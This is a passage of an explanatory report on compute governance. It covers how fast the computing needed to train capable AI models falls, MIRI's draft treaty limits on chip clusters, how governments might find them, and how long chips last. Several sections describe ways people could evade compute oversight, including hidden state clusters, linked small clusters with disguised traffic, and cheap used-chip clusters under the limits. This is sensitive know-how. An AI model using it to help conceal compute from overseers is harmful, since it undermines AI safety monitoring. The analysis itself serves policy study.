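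Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he selected every model that had reached the level with less training compute than any model before it. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the minimum training compute was falling. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted more was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

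Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are an example of such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, but took about a tenth of the computing to train. A tenfold fall in the computing needed over that period is equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year.

Critics of Scher's method pointed out that its results varied widely, with a yearly factor of 2 for one level and 30,000 for another. Part of the problem is that the model that sets the starting point may have used far more computing than it needed. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later, apparently with far less computing, though AI algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, the average yearly factor falls to 44, but the median stays at 16.

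Scher's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, not 60-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. One of his critics, asked to forecast the same data, predicted a fall of about 13-fold. The *Rosetta Stone* paper includes a similar direct estimate in an appendix, with a median of 10 and a range from 2 to 400, but describes the method as unreliable. These central estimates are closer together than the headline range of 3 to 60 suggests. At 20-fold progress, the crossing times are 1.8 years for 16 H100s, 3.5 years for the gaming card and 5 years for the phone.

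### Why the rate may differ for small machines

All three studies measured models that companies had trained on large clusters, so their findings may not apply to someone with a gaming card or a few smuggled chips.

One difference between the estimates is whether they count models distilled from larger ones. Scher counts them because developers do use existing models to train new ones. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes them from its main analysis because the computing used for the larger model contributed to the result. For oversight, the right choice depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If one exists and outsiders can query it, they can train their own models on its answers, and the faster rates apply. If governments have prevented anyone from making one, a secret developer has no dangerous model to distill and must rely on the slower kind of progress.

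Scale is another difference. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the model works on each word) might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP.

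Davidson wants to know whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more hardware, and he thinks the distortion is small for that purpose. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow much in that time. This reasoning does not apply to a gaming card, whose yearly output is about 30,000 times smaller than a run of 10^26 FLOP, because improvements that work only in large runs do not help its owner. As the requirement falls toward what small machines can do, more of the known improvements lose their effect, and the yearly factor should shrink.

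*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a rough idea of how fast the computing needed for a given performance falls, at very small scale. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or a little less than twofold per year.

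A phone running at peak speed would take almost four months to perform 10^19 operations, so that is roughly the scale that matters for phones. If progress is slightly under twofold per year, a phone would need about 24 years to reach the threshold, rather than the 8.4 in the table. But the experiment probably understates progress, because it covers only public pretraining methods. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. If so, the owner of a small machine would keep a larger share of the gains from better data than from better recipes.

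Benchmarks exaggerate progress somewhat. Developers can tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also "reason" at length before they answer, which raises their scores but takes more computing per answer. Scher considers this last point minor for catastrophic risks, since running costs tend to be low. In one study he cites, using a language model to write a working cyberattack cost about $24 per success.

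These considerations mostly favor slower rates for small machines, but the rate may be increasing. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156, seven times as fast. A lower loss can come from more computing or data as well as better algorithms, so the acceleration does not translate directly into a higher value of a.

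AI systems that do AI research could raise the rate further. Barnett warns that a model able to automate such research could drive rapid algorithmic progress without a new training run. Patel and Han add that improving a dataset largely involves trying things and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do well. If progress is sixfold a year for two years and then rises to sixtyfold a year, the gaming card crosses the threshold after 3.7 years instead of 5.8.

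Sixfold is a reasonable central planning rate for a developer who has no dangerous model to copy, and twentyfold is a sensible stress test. Threefold is too optimistic when being late would have serious consequences, because it leaves out the stages of training that have recently contributed the most.

### When a machine could run a dangerous model

Memory is the main limit on running a model. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter, but users can round the finished weights to about 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model of 32 billion parameters takes 16 GB, which fits easily on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB. A typical gaming card with 8 GB can hold about 8 billion parameters with room to spare, and a phone with 4 GB free can hold about 4 billion.

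In August 2025 Epoch AI compared models small enough to run on an RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. It found that the best models one card could run matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison covers four benchmarks, and readers can check each result against the underlying scores. For each benchmark, the table pairs the best small model of July 2025 with the most recent record-holder it had equaled or beaten.

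| Benchmark | Small model and score | Earlier frontier model and score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 74 | o1-mini, September 2024: 62 | 10 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 82 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 77 | 9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (an average of several tests) | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507: 53 | o1, December 2024: 52 | 8 months |
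| LMArena (a rating based on users' votes) | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507: 1,382 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 1,367 | 9 months |

Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, Hunyuan-4B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that is small enough for a phone, was less than a year behind the frontier on one benchmark and nearly two years behind on another. In August 2025 it scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above o1-mini's basic score of 60 from eleven months before. But it scored only 52 on MMLU-Pro, about the level of Claude 2.1, which was then more than 20 months old.

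Small models can also improve suddenly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version retrained on the output of its much larger model R1, which scored 62. The new version had the same number of parameters, so anyone whose graphics card could run the old model could get the better one by downloading a file.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open models of any size lag the frontier by 5 to 22 months. Most of these models are too large for a gaming card. The weights of the leading ones take up about 1 TB, according to Barnett. A group of 16 H100s, which is within the draft treaty's size limit, has 1.28 TB of memory and could hold such a model uncompressed. Compressed to a quarter of its size, the model would also fit in the memory of many ordinary servers, though it would run slowly.

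If the weights of a dangerous model became public, small clusters and some servers could run it the same day. High-end gaming cards could run a model of similar ability perhaps a year later, followed by typical cards and then phones. It would take between 2.5 and 9.4 years before a high-end card could even start training such a model.

The lag of about a year depends on somebody training the small model on much better hardware than gaming cards. Scher estimates that training an early version of Qwen3 30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about five years at 30% of their peak speed. Companies with large clusters did the training and gave away the result. If governments monitored those clusters and stopped the release of dangerous small models, the lag for gaming cards would grow, perhaps by several years. This policy would not stop small clusters from running a large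 model whose weights had already escaped.

How much harm one machine can do also depends on the kind of danger. A single gaming card is enough for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because only one copy has to run, at the speed of a conversation. A model that is dangerous because it can automate AI research would probably have to run in thousands of copies to outpace human researchers. That would require a large cluster, which is easier to find than a single card.

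### How small a computer could be

Algorithmic progress cannot continue forever, so the computing requirement must eventually stop falling. People disagree about whether it will reach the level of home computers first. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that it will. He thinks a system as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann could run on one gaming PC a few years after the right algorithm becomes widely known. He expects such a system to require important new ideas rather than refinements to today's language models.

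Byrnes uses the human brain as an upper limit. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries at most about one signal per second on average. He thinks each signal does at most about as much useful work as one arithmetic operation. That gives 10^14 operations per second, slightly more than the 8.3 × 10^13 of an RTX 4090, the top gaming card of 2022.

He expects the real requirement to be lower, because a programmer who understands what the brain computes does not have to imitate its cells. Emulators of the Super Nintendo games console illustrate the difference. Simulating the console almost perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, about a thousand times faster than the console itself, while programs that merely ran its games well worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

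Memory is the weaker part of the argument. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information. He reasons that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10^10 bits. He then multiplies by ten to cover the whole cortex. An RTX 4090 can read 10 GB a hundred times per second, which he considers enough for thinking at human speed. But the estimate implies that the brain uses a thousand synapses for each bit it stores. Byrnes suggests that the brain has to store the same information many times over because each synapse both holds information and calculates with it.

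Engineers who replied to him disagreed. One calculated that storing a single byte for each connection would take 68 TB, which he thought would require almost a thousand data-center chips and cost about $50 million, including supporting equipment. Jacob Cannell, another critic, argued that graphics cards are inefficient at the sparse calculations that brains perform. He put the requirement at 10^17 operations per second (100 H100s in the units used here) and the combined memory speed of about 100 gaming cards. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 operations per second (300 H100s) for a less demanding standard of human-level AI. If these estimates are right, the machines to worry about are small clusters, and human-level AI may never be a reason to oversee individual home computers.

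Recent models provide some evidence for each side. The leading open models are a hundred times larger than Byrnes's figure for the brain, so current methods are far from the efficiency he has in mind. But the small models in Epoch AI's comparison take up about 15 GB after rounding, close to his 10 GB. On several tests, they matched much larger models from less than a year earlier.

The case that large computers will remain necessary also draws on the history of the field. Patel and Han argue that research on model design mainly made larger amounts of computing usable, by keeping big training runs stable and fast, and only secondarily reduced the computing needed for a fixed result. They also note that the supply of human-written text is limited. If synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute, the largest source of gains in their experiment will run out. But both points are about pretraining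 as companies do it today, and would not apply to a different kind of learning algorithm.

Byrnes says such an algorithm might also take little computing to train. A person needs about 20 years to become a competent engineer. If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, that comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1,600 times less than the 10^26 assumed above. He is unsure how much this matters, because he expects the weights of trained models to leak eventually anyway.

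The crossing-time formula cannot predict such a discovery, but it can be used to estimate what would follow. On the day the method became known, 16 H100s could complete the training in 46 days at peak speed, or five months at 30% of peak. One gaming card would still need 20 years. If progress then continued at sixfold a year, that card could complete the training in a one-year run starting 1.7 years later.

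## Finding and registering the large clusters

Only clusters of thousands of AI chips can train a frontier model today, and they are the easiest machines to find. The most detailed public plan for putting them under oversight is the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Under its timetable, governments would register every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and finish looking for the small ones after two years.

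### What the draft treaty requires

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They would also set a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Many of these models have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but may be able to stop people from making large modifications.

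To enforce these limits, overseers must know where the chips are. The treaty therefore defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work together on a task. Three standard servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would be a covered cluster, but two would be exempt because they would only reach the limit, not exceed it.

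Owners would have to keep covered clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since someone could otherwise repair them and use them elsewhere.

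Owners would keep their property. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with added monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into larger monitored facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

### Why the limit is 16

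One reason is the time that a cluster of this size needs for training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. These times are shorter than the 24 days and nearly seven years given earlier because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and chips that run at 50% of their peak instead of 30%:

16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

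At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about a week. The owner of an exempt cluster could easily enter the monitored range without permission, but would have to keep a single run going for two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

Cost is another reason. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so a hobbyist would not cross the limit by accident. Ordinary home internet connections are also much slower than 25 gigabits per second.

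Scher and colleagues also chose 16 chips as the limit partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable," but adds that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it.

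The thresholds are judgments, unlike the running times, which are calculated. MIRI describes the ban as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty begins. That much computing cost about a million dollars in 2025 and is a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. MIRI put the threshold below the frontier as a precaution, and the treaty allows governments to change it.

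### Other places to draw the line

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a limit of about eight H100s per person. Nine would have cost at least $270,000. They argue that there is little point in finding the exact size at which a cluster becomes risky, because a limit set too low hampers a few people's projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. On another page of the site, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they ask readers not to treat their first-draft ideas as "confident or authoritative."

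Eight H100s fill one standard server. On MIRI's assumptions, they would take 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. A limit of eight instead of 16 therefore doubles the time available to catch a violator, but it also covers many more clusters of the size that is hardest to find. The book's limit applies to a person, while the treaty would let one owner keep several clusters of 16 as long as they stay apart and do not work together. Scher and colleagues accept that their limit might have to come down to eight.

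Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for clusters above about 100 H100s, while Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one above about 1,000. Both would require a license for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Under either plan, regulators would have far fewer clusters to find, but they would have to recognize a dangerous training run from the license application.

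### The timetable

An appendix to the treaty sets a deadline for each size of cluster. The last column of the table lists the methods that Scher and colleagues rate "very useful" for a government searching its own territory.

| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Deadline | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite images |
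| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | The same |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, sting operations, black-market monitoring, payments to owners |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Mandatory reporting, sting operations, black-market monitoring, payments to owners |
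| 1 | Never | 117 days | 32 years | None |

The first deadline is feasible only if governments are already tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. On day 1, officials go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next nine days, they go through the records of server makers and their sales networks and interview people who build and maintain data centers. Foreign inspectors visit places that use unusual amounts of power, such as aluminum smelters and desalination plants, to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. By day 100, owners should have reported every covered cluster, and the smaller ones are moving into monitored buildings. The authorities spend the rest of the two years looking for undeclared clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

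Scher and colleagues call the treaty's numbers their best guesses, and the deadlines and ratings of search methods are not based on any trial. The appendix also conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters, but the appendix allows two years for some of them.

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could reach 10^24 FLOP, but larger clusters in the same group could reach it much sooner. A cluster of 900 H100s would not have to be registered until day 100, yet it could complete a banned run in 13 days. A cluster of 90 could do so in about 130 days, well before its two-year deadline. The authorities could narrow this gap by registering the largest clusters in each group first.

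Scher and colleagues expect the early stages to cover most of the chips. They fitted a statistical curve to the public dataset of AI supercomputers described earlier and used it to estimate how many clusters of each size exist. The dataset is far from complete, so the estimate for small clusters is an extrapolation. The conclusion that the early stages would cover most chips is safer, because so few companies own most of them.

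### How far each method of search reaches

Sales and ownership records cover the most chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, however. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI had located facilities with only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. By August 2026, its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. Governments could locate a much larger share because they can order companies to disclose locations. The United States already requires chipmakers to verify some buyers' identities and to check how securely those buyers' own customers keep the chips. Astral Codex Ten dates these rules to January 2026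 and connects them with a policy of selling certain chips to China. Such rules create records only for new sales, so they do not show what happened to chips sold earlier.

Satellite images work well for finding large sites. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. Such a site usually has cooling towers, which only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have. Smaller clusters are harder to identify this way, because 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

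One small test supports a limit of about 10 megawatts. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100s depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. US officials have identified 137 of the mines. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, is hard to distinguish from those of millions of mid-size commercial customers. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home car chargers.

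Informants may be more useful for small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that splitting AI development among many small sites would weaken satellite surveillance and inspections, but that whistleblower programs and records of each chip's movements could still work. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful, because smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Each view is plausible for some cases. Someone with 16 chips in a basement may have no employees to report the site, but a project that links fifty such basements needs many people to keep the secret.

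The evidence therefore supports the first deadlines better than the later ones. A prepared government could probably register nearly all private clusters above 10,000 chips within days, and most of those above 1,000 within weeks if it could compel sellers to open their records. Below 100 chips, a register would mainly list universities and companies that obey the law, and finding the other owners would depend on informants, undercover work and luck.

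### No sharp line between an AI chip and a gaming card

The treaty defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI, including graphics and neural processors, and the term can also cover other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. It leaves the precise definition to an annex that nobody has written. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on a cluster's total speed and memory.

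This approach works for a data center, but it could bring some ordinary places under the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By the counts given earlier, this is about right for high-end gaming cards but greatly overstates the capacity of ordinary PCs. Matching the speed of 16 H100s takes 48 to 160 high-end gaming cards, so a large gaming venue or an animation studio could own a covered cluster.

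The memory limit would affect even more places. Exceeding the speed limit takes over 500 typical gaming cards, but exceeding the memory limit of 1,280 GB takes only 161 cards with 8 GB each. Many laptops have a graphics processor that shares the machine's main memory. If the annex counted that memory, an office with 81 laptops of 16 GB each would have a covered cluster, although the laptops together have less than a fifth of the speed of one H100. The memory limit would not cover ordinary servers, because their memory does not belong to an AI chip, even though some could slowly run a large model.

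Price is a simpler test. Astral Codex Ten reassures readers that an H100 costs $40,000, so any cheaper device does not contain one. Laptop owners can use this test to see that the rules for AI chips do not apply to their machines, but it would not stop someone who wanted to evade the rules. At $2,500 each, the high-end gaming cards needed to match 16 H100s would cost between $120,000 and $400,000, less than the H100s. The gaming cards would be slower in practice because they have less memory and slower links.

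An annex could list chips by model number, which inspectors and customs officers could check easily. Someone would have to revise the list with every new product and decide each time whether to include the best gaming cards. If the list includes them, private homes could be subject to search. The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that control on the scale proposed would already intrude heavily on privacy. Its author, who helped advise the US government on AI chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect dangerous uses of chips without compromising other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. A broader definition of an AI chip would extend this intrusion to many more people.

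### Clusters that governments hide

A government can use subpoenas and police to search for private clusters. Its rivals also need evidence that it is not hiding clusters of its own. Barnett points out that states may have many AI chips in military data centers that they do not want foreigners to see, and that they might stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

Even a very large hidden cluster could be hard to rule out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a military could power a hidden site without using the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the amount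 of training compute the treaty bans in under three hours and match the largest known training run in about two months. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 19 months to match that run.

Counting chips helps limit how large a secret program could be. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought most of their chips through channels that leave records. But a count that missed 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 would leave out 200,000 H100-equivalents. As further checks, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that suppliers of other specialized data-center equipment could disclose their sales, and that inspectors could compare buildings with their plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

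The treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected undeclared site. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, must approve these inspections by consensus, so the treaty as drafted seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still rely on its spies and satellites and treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion, but it would not have the proof that the treaty is meant to supply.

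### A limit that has to keep falling

A limit of 16 chips gives the same protection only while the computing needed to train a given model stays the same. If that amount falls by a factor of a each year, the limit must fall at the same rate, to 16/a^t chips after t years, so that an unmonitored cluster would still need two years to train the model. The table uses the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then the central planning rate and the stress test suggested earlier.

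| Years after the limit takes effect | Threefold yearly fall | Sixfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a limit lowered to match would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6 after three years, equal to two to six high-end gaming cards. With a sixfold yearly fall, it would equal two or three typical gaming cards, and with a twentyfold fall, one ordinary PC. If governments left the limit at 16 and the yearly fall were threefold, an exempt cluster could, after three years, do in 27 days what took two years when the treaty began.

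Linking exempt clusters would have a similar effect. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if working together over the internet didn't slow them down. The treaty counts them as one cluster, but an inspector who found one site would see only 16 chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which the treaty already does, and then lowering their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He notes that competent adversaries might be able to disguise the traffic.

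Lowering the limit would be quick, but finding the clusters it newly covers would take much longer. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, and the Executive Council could then make the change permanent. If the limit had to fall threefold each year, it would need to be 1.8 H100s by year 2, when the authorities are due to finish registering clusters of 16. It would drop below a single H100 after two and a half years at that rate, about a year and a half at sixfold, and eleven months at twentyfold. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on AI research largely to prevent this, since their own timetable gives "Never" as the date for registering single chips.

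## Waiting for old machines to be replaced

A government could require a governance feature in every new computer and let the old ones wear out. Even a small cluster or a gaming card in a spare room, which a search can miss, will eventually stop working. Officials would not have to search homes, pay owners or confiscate anything. How long this takes depends on how fast old machines disappear, when the last unmonitored machine is sold, and how many can safely remain.

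### How fast a stock of machines shrinks

Let N0 be the number of unmonitored machines of one class on the day that sales of such machines end, and let h be the half-life of the class in years. After t years the number left is:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(−t/h)

The formula assumes that the same fraction of the remaining machines disappears each year. Falling to 10% of the starting number takes 3.3 half-lives, and falling to 1% takes about 6.6. Reaching 1% therefore takes about 20 years if the half-life is three years, and about 33 years if it is five.

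The formula gives a half-life of 0.69 times the average life. The table applies it to the average lives assumed in the earlier counts of machines. It includes two estimates for AI chips because the evidence on how long they last conflicts.

| Class | Average life, years | Half-life, years | 10% remains after | 1% remains after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 4.2 | 2.9 | 10 years | 19 years |
| Gaming cards and ordinary servers | 5 | 3.5 | 12 years | 23 years |
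| PCs | 6 | 4.2 | 14 years | 28 years |
| AI chips, if owners scrap them after 3 to 6 years | 3 to 6 | 2.1 to 4.2 | 7 to 14 years | 14 to 28 years |
| AI chips, if they leave use only by failing | 10.6 | 7.3 | 24 years | 49 years |

Even one percent would be 50 million phones or 2 million gaming cards. A million gaming cards gathered in one place would match several hundred thousand data-center chips.

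Real machines can disappear earlier or later than the formula implies. Parts fail more often as they age, which removes the last machines sooner. But some owners keep a computer for 15 years while others replace theirs after two, so the machines that survive the first decade tend to belong to owners who replace them slowly, which delays their disappearance. The dates beyond about 20 years are therefore only rough guides.

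### How long data-center chips last

Most of the public argument over how long AI chips last concerns accounting. A company that spreads the cost of its chips over more years reports higher profits at first. Amazon lengthened its schedule for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). It moved from five years to six in 2024 and later returned to five for some equipment, according to the technology blog dshr (2025). The investor Jim Chanos has suggested that Meta's AI chips may be worth running for only two or three years. These figures are estimates of when a newer chip becomes a better use of a company's space and electricity, and the old chip usually still works at that point.

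Some of the best physical evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220, or 22%, had a recorded failure, many at around three and a half years. The share that would have failed in seven full years is probably higher, because the laboratory installed more than 10,000 newer GPUs from 2016 onward and must have removed many of the older ones before they failed.

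Two other works draw very different conclusions from Titan. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes the average GPU in Titan to have lasted 2.8 years before failing and so assumes that 30% of computing capacity wears out each year, a half-life of 2.3 years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at the best-cooled third of Titan, where over 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, over 90% had survived in the coolest positions within that third and over 60% in the warmest. At the rate in *GATE*, only about 17% would have survived six years. More than three quarters of Titan's older GPUs never had a recorded failure, which is also hard to reconcile with that rate.

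Goedecke also traced the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" under heavy use to an anonymous Google engineer, apparently speaking in a paid interview for investors. An anonymous account then posted it on social media.

Operators' practices suggest that chips stay in use longer. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Microsoft's cloud kept three older Nvidia models until seven to nine years after their launch, according to *On GPU Depreciation* (ornncompute). At Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, GPUs do intensive work for five or six years and lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026).

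David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gives a middle estimate. In *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), he estimates that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors. A constant 9% failure rate gives the half-life of 7.3 years in the last row of the table. Epoch AI considers a life of three to six years likely. Five years is a reasonable half-life for planning and seven is a cautious one, because a chip can keep working for someone else after its first owner retires it.

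### Replaced machines that keep working

When people replace a computer, they may sell it, give it away, put it in a drawer or send it to a recycler who breaks it up. Only breaking it up shrinks the installed base. Sales figures and upgrade surveys measure replacement, so they make old machines seem to disappear faster than they do. In *What would you do with that old GPU?*, the security firm Trail of Bits reports asking around about what happens to ten-year-old server GPUs and finding nobody who could answer.

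Many old chips end up on the secondhand market. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked eBay prices for two Nvidia data-center chips. The V100 fell from $10,000 at its launch in 2018 to about $60 by March 2026, and the A100 fell from $12,000 to $1,900. They also built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from used parts, including the processors, memory and network cards, and ran it for a year. The cluster cost them $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026.

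At their rated peak speed, those 128 chips equal about 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Their 2,048 GB of memory is well over the treaty's limit of 1,280 GB. A buyer of old chips can get that speed for less than $25,000, rather than the $500,000 that was supposed to keep hobbyists below the limit.

The cluster was reliable despite its age. In a year of continuous use, one GPU, two network cards and five ordinary processors failed. Restarts fixed the other 50 incidents. The team had tested the used chips first and rejected weak ones, so untested chips would be less reliable.

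But rated speed overstates what old hardware can do. Eight H100s ran a 70-billion-parameter model about 13 times as fast as the whole cluster, although they have half its peak speed. The old chips also used so much electricity per word that Cao and colleagues recommend them only where power is cheap. This would matter more to a business than to someone who wanted a computer that no overseer could check.

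Old chips fall behind new ones more slowly in memory than in arithmetic speed. The speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), while the size and speed of their memory have doubled only about every 3.3 years. At these rates, a new chip is about 11 times as fast at arithmetic as a five-year-old one, but its memory is less than three times as large and as fast. Running a finished model depends mainly on memory, so a retired chip stays useful for running models long after it has become a poor choice for training them.

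Much larger numbers of powerful chips will reach this market later. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that the price of renting an H100 had fallen 70%, from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50. If H100s lose value as V100s did, one will cost a few hundred dollars in the early 2030s. Resale also moves chips from a few large companies that keep inventories to thousands of buyers who do not, so they become harder to find as they age.

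Households also hold on to their machines. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* cites the RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021, as evidence that players were changing their operating system in late 2026 without rushing to buy new hardware. The earlier count of 5 billion leaves out unused phones in drawers, but many of them would work again after charging.

### When the clock starts

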